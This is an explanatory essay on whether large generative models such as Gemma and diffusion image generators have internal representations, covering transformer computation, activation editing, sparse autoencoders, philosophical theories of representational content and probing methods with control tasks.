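# What large generative models represent internally, and whether this can be understood without benchmark-style metrics

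## How generative models compute, and where their internal representations are

A large generative model is a neural network trained on a very large number of examples to produce text, images or other material. Chatbots use generative models of language, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn written descriptions into pictures. These systems compute long lists of numbers between the input and the output, and researchers commonly call these lists internal representations. The name implies that the numbers stand for something, such as a word, a fact or the outline of an object. Machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the numbers do stand for anything, and about what evidence would settle the question.

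A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes the result on (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A language model is a neural network whose basic task is to estimate the probability of the next piece of text given everything before it. Most language models are transformers, and the easiest way to see a transformer's internal states is to follow one input through it.

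### One sentence through a transformer

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (*MicroLens*, 2026) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with roughly four billion weights. The model continued with "Austin", with a probability of 92%. The answer depends on two facts missing from the prompt, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

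A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and the Dallas prompt comes to roughly ten tokens. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers, called the token's embedding, and "Dallas" starts with the same embedding in every text.

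The vector then passes through 34 layers, each of which changes it by addition. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + *a* + *f*

where *h* is the vector at one token, *a* is the output of an attention block and *f* the output of a feed-forward block. The running total at each token is the residual stream, a term that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since layers only ever add to it, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have contributed. A contribution stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

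Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At the last token, "is", each head multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights to get a shorter vector, the query. Other matrices give every token a key and a value. The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score called the dot product. It converts these scores into positive proportions that sum to one and adds up the values, weighted by these proportions. A last matrix maps the sum back to 2,560 numbers. The head uses only "is" and the tokens before it in this calculation. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

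Zahedi and colleagues found roughly where in the network the information moves from one token to another. They ran the same question about Oakland and copied single vectors from that run into the Dallas run. Copying the vector at the city's token changed the answer at layer 24 or below and had no effect from layer 25 on. The pattern was reversed for the vector at "is". So by layer 25, attention had carried the information that the answer depended on from the city to the end of the sentence.

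After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 262,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives a set of probabilities called the next-token distribution. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

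An activation is the vector a network holds at one layer and one position while processing an input. A ten-token sentence in a 34-layer model produces 340 activations in the residual stream, or about 870,000 numbers. Most of the interesting representations are between the first and last layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the residual stream encodes little more than the current token's identity at the first layer, and that the next-token prediction can be read directly from it at the last.

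Some newer models change how layers pass information to later layers. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, examine a design that gives each token several parallel residual streams, which learned matrices mix at every layer. They point out that most methods for studying the inside of a network assume a single stream. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists two large models that use this design, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, with four streams each. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that layers in Kimi K3, a model with 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, draw on earlier layers through an attention score. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the motive is that the ordinary sum counts every layer's output equally, so each layer's share shrinks as the total grows with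 depth. Much of what researchers have found about internal states comes from models that use the ordinary sum.

### Where the numbers come from

Training sets the weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a loss function scores the result. The usual loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Austin", the loss is about 0.08 when the model gave it 92% and about 4.6 when the model gave it 1%. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the training data, which was four trillion tokens for the four-billion-weight Gemma. (Gemma's developers also used knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of another model.) A chat model gets further training on sample conversations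 and on human rankings of its replies.

No engineer decided what the activation at "Dallas" should hold in layer 21. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so any order in the activations is a by-product of the search for weights that predict well. A network trained to predict tokens may still contain something more sophisticated than token prediction, and one has to examine the trained network to find out. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for ruling this out based on the training objective, because doing so treats the objective as a complete description of what the system does.

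Looking for representations requires distinguishing a model's weights, activations and output. The weights are fixed after training and are the same for every prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular input. Replacing Dallas with Oakland leaves the four billion weights unchanged but changes the activations from that token onward. The output is the final probability distribution and the text the system draws from it. Two prompts can lead to the same output, "Austin", through quite different activations.

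### Image generators

Diffusion image generators are trained on pictures to which their developers have added random noise, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and runs the same network many times, removing some of the estimated noise at each step. In most versions of Stable Diffusion, the network is a U-Net, which operates on a compressed form of the picture. The first half of a U-Net lowers the resolution in stages to a narrow middle, called the bottleneck, and the second half raises it again. Cross-attention layers bring in the written prompt, while self-attention layers have more to do with spatial layout, according to work reviewed in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026). Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a transformer, a shift that *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion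 Transformers* (2026) traces.

Each activation in such a system belongs to a layer, a position in the image and a denoising step, so there are many candidates to study. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (2021), researchers trained a small classifier to identify the kind of object at each pixel from activations in the upsampling half of a U-Net. Activations from later denoising steps typically worked better. The best place to look is still not obvious. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) favours the bottleneck in U-Nets and the middle-to-deep self-attention layers in transformers, but *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025) cites several studies in which blocks in the upsampling half were the most useful for other tasks.

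### Directions in activation space

Researchers usually describe what an activation contains in terms of directions. Suppose a model's activations were pairs of numbers, which could be drawn as arrows on paper. Let one activation be *h* = (3, 1), and suppose the arrow *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stands for "Texas". Their dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, measures how far *h* extends along *d*, or loosely how much "Texas" the activation holds. Adding 2*d* to *h* gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the dot product by exactly 2, to 4.6.

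The arrow (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to *d* and could stand for an unrelated property, such as whether the text is in English. The addition changed both entries in the list, but the activation's measure along this arrow is still −1.8, so only the property that *d* stands for has changed.

Neither entry means anything by itself in this example, and Elhage and colleagues argue that the same is true of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would change the entries but not the model's behavior. There is more reason to examine individual entries inside a feed-forward block, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

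Zahedi and colleagues made an edit of this kind in 2,560 dimensions. They found directions for "Texas" and "California" using a method that Gurnee and colleagues developed. It estimates, as an average over many texts, which small changes to an activation make a given word more likely in the output. At the "Dallas" token in layer 21, Zahedi and colleagues removed the activation's component along the Texas direction and added four times that amount along the California direction. The model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, with a probability of 89%. Random edits never redirected the answer in their trials.

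### Representations and scores

Whether the activation in such an experiment represented Texas depends on what counts as a representation. In much of the technical literature, it would count as one even without the experiment. Rai and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both say in footnotes that they use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. Millière and Buckner observe that practitioners often apply the term "representation" to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. Philosophers and cognitive scientists typically require more, including that the system uses the information and that the state can be wrong.

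Machine learning researchers often prefer to settle disputes by computing a score. An engineering-style metric is a number that researchers compute by a fixed procedure and use to rank models or methods, whether or not it explains anything. The 89% for Sacramento is not such a metric, because it is evidence about a hypothesis on a particular activation and doesn't rank models or methods.

The standard example for a model is accuracy on a test set, the share of a fixed list of questions that it answers correctly. In a test by Zahedi and colleagues, Gemma correctly answered 25 of 46 questions of the Dallas type about U.S. cities, an accuracy of 54%. Anyone can run another model on the same list and compare. The score doesn't show how the model fails, which was informative here. Most errors across this list and a similar one for world cities stopped halfway, with answers such as "Florida" for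 Tampa. Companies track such scores over time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule) on which AI systems reproduced the required results about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated it, leaving little room to tell better systems apart.

Researchers also score their own methods. They train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and they hope each direction will correspond to something recognisable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that earlier work judged these networks mainly by how interpretable the individual directions were and by reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation and the rewritten one. A common measure of this error is the fraction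 of variance unexplained, which is the average squared distance between activation and reconstruction divided by the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if the reconstruction is always the mean.

A sparse autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still reconstruct them poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, in which about 99.9% of the variance at the layer they examined lies along a single direction. Their autoencoders reproduced that direction almost exactly and so explained 99.96% of the variance overall. They missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions, but this barely lowered the total because those directions hold only about 0.1% of the variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)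 reports a different weakness in this measure. A dictionary whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary trained one.

Accuracy and reconstruction error don't directly show whether the activation at "Dallas" represents Texas. This leaves two questions about a generative model's internal states. The first is what they represent, if anything. The second is whether an answer must be validated by such metrics, or whether observing a structure across many cases and testing it by changing activations can give researchers knowledge without a score.

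## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

Any claim that a model represents something involves a state inside the model and what that state stands for. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it stands for the content. On a street map of Toronto, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the layout of the streets. In a language model, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations at one layer, and the content might be that the subject of the sentence is plural.

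Machine learning researchers often use the word "feature" both for an internal state and for the thing it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from two influential papers on the inside of neural networks. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network, but they also used the word for things in a picture, such as dog heads. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the color red as an example of a feature and also described features as directions in activation space.

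When a researcher reports that an image classifier has a "dog feature", the claim could be about the vehicle (the internal state that does the representing) or the content (what that state represents). The researcher could mean that a certain direction responds strongly to the dog pictures in a test set, or that the direction stands for dogs rather than for anything that looks fluffy. Good evidence for the first claim does not settle the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) draws the same distinction for language models, separating the question of whether a model represents causes in the real world or only the distribution of words from the question of whether single neurons or directions do the representing.

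It can also be unclear what carries the content (the vehicle). Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a transformer probably has several kinds of vehicle. A direction can carry content, and so can the distance between two activations, because attention heads compute dot products and so respond to such relations. The weights may also store contents of their own.

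### Three conditions

If every activation counts as a representation, then saying that the activation at "Dallas" represents Texas doesn't explain why the model answered "Austin". *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns stricter conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests that researchers can run on a network.

She treats a model as a system *S* that turns an input *s* into an output, and cuts it in two at some layer. The upstream system takes in *s* and produces an activation *h*(*s*). The downstream system turns *h*(*s*) into the output. The task *D* is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and *h*(*D*) is the whole pattern of activations that the system produces over those inputs. Finally, *Z* is a property with a fixed set of labels, such as singular and plural, and every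 input has a true label. On Harding's account, *h*(*D*) represents *Z* if three conditions hold:

- Information: *h*(*D*) carries information about *Z*.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: *h*(*s*) can, at least in principle, be wrong about *Z* for some input.

According to Harding, the information is in the pattern across activations, not in any single one. An observer can't learn anything about grammatical number from one list of 2,560 values without knowing how such lists vary from sentence to sentence.

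Subject-verb agreement shows how the tests work. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", because the subject is "keys". The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". The hypothesis is that a model that chooses correctly represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

For the information condition, Harding uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

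*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the average uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the subjects in the test sentences are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If seeing the activation always makes one label 90% likely, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information about number. Researchers usually can't calculate this information directly, so they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from *h*(*s*). The probe's expected loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well on new sentences shows that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information about the label.

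This condition could hold even if the downstream system did not use information about number. To test whether it does, researchers remove only that information from *h*(*s*) and check whether the output gets worse. Lasri and colleagues (2022), cited by Millière and Buckner, erased number information from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at agreement.

It is difficult to edit one property of an internal state without changing others. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which a model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose that an edit aimed at grammatical number makes the two verbs about equally likely. The model may have been using number, but the result might be the same if the edit also scrambled information about which words belong together, because the model could then no longer identify the subject.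 Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions before and after the edit. Because no one can check every property, she suggests checking those that appear in some plausible rival explanation.

Under Harding's misrepresentation condition, *h*(*s*) misrepresents *Z* if moving *h*(*s*) toward the true label, with other information unchanged, improves the output. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the reason is that *h*(*s*) encodes the subject as plural, the probe should read "plural", and shifting the activation until the probe reads "singular" should make "is" more likely. An activation that carries no information about number doesn't misrepresent it.

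An error in the output can also have other causes. When Gemma gave "Florida" as the capital of the state containing Tampa, its activations may have represented the state correctly, and the failure may have come at the next step. Harding's test would distinguish this kind of error from one caused by a wrong representation, since correcting a representation that was already correct should not change the output.

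Harding offers her conditions as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a complete definition. She accepts that representation will come in degrees, because real experiments only approximate the ideal edits.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a similar list of four conditions. The state carries information about something, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behavior related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behavior. Behavior is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman argues that the conditions are jointly sufficient for representation and leaves open whether they are necessary.

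The causal condition keeps the list from applying to nearly everything. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveler does with the map has to do with ink. Yetman also rejects the common idea that representations must help a system succeed. Someone who always reads the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost, but they are still holding a map. By the same reasoning, a model trained to always name a wrong capital would still need an internal state representing Texas, at least to avoid saying "Austin".

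### Flies, bees and plural nouns

A frog snaps when a certain state occurs in its nervous system. Flies usually set this state off, but sometimes a bee does. If the state represents whatever sets it off, its content is "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The same applies to any other cause, so on this view no state is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Looking at how the frog uses the state doesn't solve it, because the frog snaps at both flies and bees.

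Language models raise the same problem. Suppose researchers find a state in a model that responds to nearly all plural subjects, but also to some singular subjects with a plural noun nearby, as in "The key to the cabinets". We could interpret the state as meaning "the subject is plural", in which case it is wrong about the key. We could also interpret it as meaning "the subject or a noun near the verb is plural", in which case it is right and the error is in the later layers that rely on it.

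The probe can't settle this, because the researcher chose its labels. Harding's correction test can't either, because we would expect pushing the state toward "singular" to improve the verb on either reading. Millière and Buckner accept that, while experiments can show that a state carries information and affects the output, only a theory of content can supply the standard for counting the state as correct or incorrect.

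A researcher can narrow the choice between two properties a model might represent by finding edits that change one and not the other. If no such edit exists because the two properties nearly always occur together in the training text, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which one the model represents.

### What fixes the content

Theories of content differ in what they require, beyond correlation, for a state to represent something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) applies most of the main theories to language models. The ambiguous plural state is a useful test for each.

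Informational theories stay closest to correlation. In Fred Dretske's version, a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is true is 1. To allow for error, Dretske tied a state's content to the information it carried at the end of a learning period. If a frog's state responded only to flies during learning, the frog would be wrong when a bee later triggered it. A language model has an unusually clear learning period, its training. But the plural state probably responded to some singular subjects until the end of training, so the probability that the subject was plural was never 1, and only the disjunctive content meets Dretske's strict standard. Other informational theorists require only that the state raise the probability, and by that standard the plural state carries information about both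 candidates.

Jerry Fodor instead explained what a state represents by how its causes depend on each other. Both zebras and mules painted to look like zebras can trigger a person's concept of a zebra. The concept is about zebras because the mules trigger it only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if painted mules never did. On this theory, the plural state represents plural subjects if nearby plural nouns trigger it only because plural subjects do. One could look for evidence by training a second model on text in which verbs never agree with their subjects and checking whether nearby plural nouns still trigger such a state.

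Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because indicating that thing helped the creature's ancestors survive and reproduce. Error is possible because a state can fail to perform its function. Karen Neander argues that a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because toads with such states were better at catching flies. Some ambiguity remains, since flies, food and small, dark, moving objects went together in the toad's past. A bee is also a small, dark, moving object, so on Neander's account a toad that snaps at one has seen it correctly but been unlucky.

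Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training keeps weights that lower a model's loss, much as natural selection kept useful traits in the toad. Unlike random mutation, training moves the weights toward lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because both processes create a standard of success and failure. Teleosemantics also gives the clearest account of what the plural state represents. Tracking the subject helps the model predict the verb, while responding to "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets" makes the prediction worse. So on this view, the state means that the subject is plural, and its response to "cabinets" is a malfunction.

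The usual objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses. Swampman is physically indistinguishable from an ordinary person but lacks that person's history. He would talk and act like the person, but teleosemantics bases content on history, so it implies that his states would represent nothing. The same would be true of a file of random numbers that happened to match Gemma's weights, even though it would pass every probing and editing test that Gemma passes. If teleosemantics is right, experiments on a network can't by themselves show that it represents anything, because researchers also need to know how it got its weights.

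Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics combines several of these ideas. As Harding summarizes it, a component represents a property when it carries information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behavior that selection or learning has stabilized. Shea also accepts a match in structure in place of correlation. Harding points out that it isn't clear which process does the stabilizing in a language model. The candidates include pretraining on text, later tuning for a particular use, and perhaps in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If in-context learning counts, a state could come to represent something for the length of one conversation.

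According to structural theories, internal states represent a domain when relations among the states mirror relations within the domain, as distances between marks on a map mirror distances between places. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that a text-only model's states for color words stand in some of the same relations as the colors people perceive. However, the same structure can fit several domains, and Millière and Buckner note that such matches are easy to find. Most structural theorists therefore also require that the system use the match. A distinction with only two values, such as grammatical number, has very little structure, so these theories are more useful for colors or places.

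On conceptual role theories, a state gets its content from its connections with other states, such as the inferences it supports, and needs no direct link to the world. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models can learn such roles from text, and pointed out that "justice" has a meaning although it refers to no clear object. The plural state would mean "plural" because it leads to "are", "they" and "these". Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If every connection contributes to meaning, a small change anywhere in the network could change the content of every state. It is also hard to derive the conditions under which a state is true from a pattern of connections. Ned Block's original theory also required a state's role to extend from the senses to behavior, and a text-only model doesn't straightforwardly have either.

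Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet the requirements of all the theories they survey, and that there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. The evidence for these requirements is uneven, but they seem right that no major naturalistic theory rules out representation in language models. This doesn't settle what any particular state represents. The theories give different answers even for the simple plural state, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what in the world language models represent.

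### Whether a model trained on text can represent anything else

Grammatical number is a property of language, so a language model could represent it even if it could represent only text. The Texas direction is a harder case because, according to a well-known argument, nothing in a language model could be about Texas itself.

One argument against the view that language models represent the world assumes that a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. It also assumes that a network's states get their functions from training, and that pretraining rewards only the prediction of tokens. If so, a state can only have the function of tracking facts about text, for example that "Austin" is likely after certain words. Millière and Buckner cite Butlin (2021) for the central worry, that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective to give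 internal states a function that involves the world.

This is a better argument than the claim that language models only predict tokens, since that is what developers trained them to do. It is compatible with a model's states being complex and carrying plenty of information about Texas. Its conclusion is only that carrying this information is not the states' function.

Some people deny that the states carry any information about the world, since a text-only model has never seen a city or a cat. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects the two. One thing can also carry information about another without either causing the other. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

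The dispute about function is harder. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. A model with some grasp of physics will better predict the words of a physics textbook, so training on prediction may select for states that track physical facts. Similarly, natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, but we still take a toad's visual states to represent more than the number of its offspring.

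The parallel is imperfect, because flies themselves help the toad survive, whereas cities affect a model's loss only through what people have written about them. Many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and wherever a training text contains this mistake, a network lowers its loss by predicting "Sydney". Pretraining therefore selects for states that track what people write about capitals, which is usually but not always correct. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, says that any theory extending representation to such systems must show that training selected states for tracking the world, and not merely for tracking human representations of it. The same condition applies to models trained on photographs, which people also produce and select.

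Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to meet this challenge by looking at a later stage of training. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner can go from symbol to symbol forever without finding out what any of them refers to. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the one at issue is reference, the connection between an internal state and a thing in the world. They don't claim that grounded states would amount to understanding.

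Their answer relies on fine-tuning, the later training of a chat model on human rankings of its replies. People rank replies partly on factual accuracy. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, fine-tuning therefore selects internal states that help produce replies meeting a standard that involves the world. A state that tracks which city is the capital of Texas helps produce accurate replies, and fine-tuning preserves or strengthens it for that reason. This gives the state the function it didn't get from pretraining. If the argument is right, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't be enough.

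This seems to be the best available reply, since it accepts the demanding assumption about function and still reaches the opposite conclusion. Its weakness is that it relies on human raters, who prefer answers they believe are accurate. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, and training will again select for agreement with human opinion. The reply is more convincing where raters look things up, or where the reward depends on a result that opinion can't change, such as whether a program runs. How far a model's states are about the world may therefore depend on the subject and on how its developers trained it.

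The assumption about function is also open to challenge. A structural or conceptual role theorist doesn't need it, and Yetman's four conditions don't mention a state's purpose. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about the octopus test, a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A highly intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. Then an islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller use the case to argue that the octopus can't know what the messages are about. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about this. They think the octopus carries information about the catapult, but that we can't tell from the story whether it has internal states with the right causes, structure or history.

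### Doubts about representation talk

The most sweeping doubt is an error theory, which Harding describes and leaves open. It draws on David Marr's three levels for explaining a system that processes information: which inputs lead to which outputs, the algorithm and the representations it operates on, and how the physical or numerical machinery works. According to the error theory, language models have inputs, outputs, vectors and matrices, but no explanation of them at the middle level is true. Any explanation that mentions a representation of number, for example, would be false.

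An error theory about syntax would need another explanation for the results on agreement. Yetman considers the main alternative, that models memorize their training text and look up likely continuations, and argues that it fails in some important cases, which seem to include agreement. Millière and Buckner describe work by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them, although they had no examples of this to look up. This result counts against an error theory about syntax, but an error theory could still be right about other claims, such as the claim that a model represents a user's intentions.

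Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories of representation can't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations, because each starts from a system that already has some. Teleosemantics, for instance, explains content by the way selection favored states that guide behavior. But a state can guide behavior in the relevant sense only if other parts of the organism already use it as a guide, and that use is what needed explaining.

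Wu also distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from full representations. A full representation is about something, later processing responds to its content and not just to its position in a statistical space, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure for the system itself. Wu doesn't claim to prove that language models lack full representations, but thinks their performance fits the view that they have only encodings, because they did well where word statistics pointed to the right answer and badly where the statistics didn't.

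That evidence is weak. The studies of language models that Wu cites date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. People also reason worse when logic conflicts with familiar associations. Millière and Buckner note that people tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and no one infers from this that people have no representations.

Wu's requirement about error is harder to dismiss. In Harding's correction test, the researcher supplies the true label, so the test shows that a state is wrong by the researcher's standard. Showing that it is wrong by any standard of the model's own requires a further argument. Teleosemanticists would point to the loss function as that standard. It is fair to ask whether a loss function used only during training still sets a standard for the finished model, though the same question applies to evolution and the toad.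 The problem about origins is less serious, because Wu accepts that a theory can explain what a state represents without explaining how representation began.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* starts from how philosophers of science think about models and maps, which represent things for the people who use them. Ruyant prefers the view that norms of use determine what a model or map represents. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, but it is still a map of Lisbon. Ruyant argues that taking a chatbot's output as a direct description of the world is a similar misuse. When a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the token stands for an English word, not a type of astronomical object. One reason is that many tokens are only pieces of words, and a piece of a word doesn't stand for a piece of a thing. On this account, a language model represents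 a class of appropriate texts, and a chatbot's reply is a fictional member of that class. The model's makers define the class when they filter the training data and fine-tune the model.

Ruyant's conclusion concerns what the whole model represents for its users, whereas Harding asks what a component does for the rest of the system. Both could be right, since a reply could be a fiction for its reader while states inside the model track whether a noun is singular or plural. The point about pieces of words is also weaker inside the network, where attention combines information from many tokens into one activation.

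A last group of philosophers accept talk of representation but make weaker claims about it. Frances Egan, whose work Wu discusses, treats contents as something theorists assign to states to explain a system, rather than as properties the states have by themselves. Harding says that her approach, which starts with tests and leaves the choice of theory for later, could count as a form of "representational pragmatism", a label she takes from Rosa Cao. Yetman quotes Cao for the related requirement that changing a representation should change the system's behavior in a way that makes sense given what the state supposedly represents.

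A pragmatist could settle the case of the plural state by asking which reading explains more. If "the subject is plural" predicts the model's verbs in new sentences better than "a noun near the verb is plural", that is a good reason to prefer it, though a researcher with a different purpose might reasonably choose another reading. This fits the way researchers already work and lets them make progress while philosophers disagree about Swampman. But the state's content then depends partly on who is explaining it. Harnad wanted to know whether a machine's states could mean something without an interpreter, and a pragmatist must either leave that question unanswered or deny that it needs an answer.

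## Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

A model's activations can carry information that the model does not use. Testing Harding's conditions of information and use therefore requires different experiments, mainly probes for information and changes to activations for use.

### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, a researcher starts with labeled inputs, such as sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech. The researcher runs the model on them and stores one layer's activation at each word. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activation, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

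The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each label by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adding a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe has nonlinear units between the activation and the scores, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe and a multilayer probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. The linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and the multilayer probe 97.3%. These accuracies alone don't establish that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probes could have learned them from the nearly 40,000 labeled sentences they were trained on. A probe that can identify which word an activation came from could memorize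 that "cabinet" is a noun. As long as activations lose no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task.

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to also train the same probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorize the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

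In an invented example, two probes predict whether a noun is singular or plural. For the control task, a researcher flips a coin for each noun, and "keys" gets heads while "cabinet" and "dogs" get tails. The first probe scores 96% on number and 91% on the coin flips, so its selectivity is 5 percentage points. The second scores 94% and 58%, for a selectivity of 36. The first probe is slightly more accurate, but it may have memorized most of the nouns. The second is bad at memorizing, since its 58% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its 94% is better evidence of what the activations encode.

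The two probes had similar accuracy on real parts of speech. On random ones, the multilayer probe scored 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, while the linear probe scored 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, one multilayer probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. Shrinking the multilayer probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

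Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

If that is right, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. A random label depends only on the word, so activations that make the word easy to identify also make the control task easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a probing method that had looked highly selective by other tests learned 74% of the random tags. Low selectivity therefore means that the probe's accuracy can't establish whether a property is present in the activations, not that the property is missing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity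 the same way.

A control is only useful if it tests for the shortcut that could explain a probe's score. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. The average margin for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

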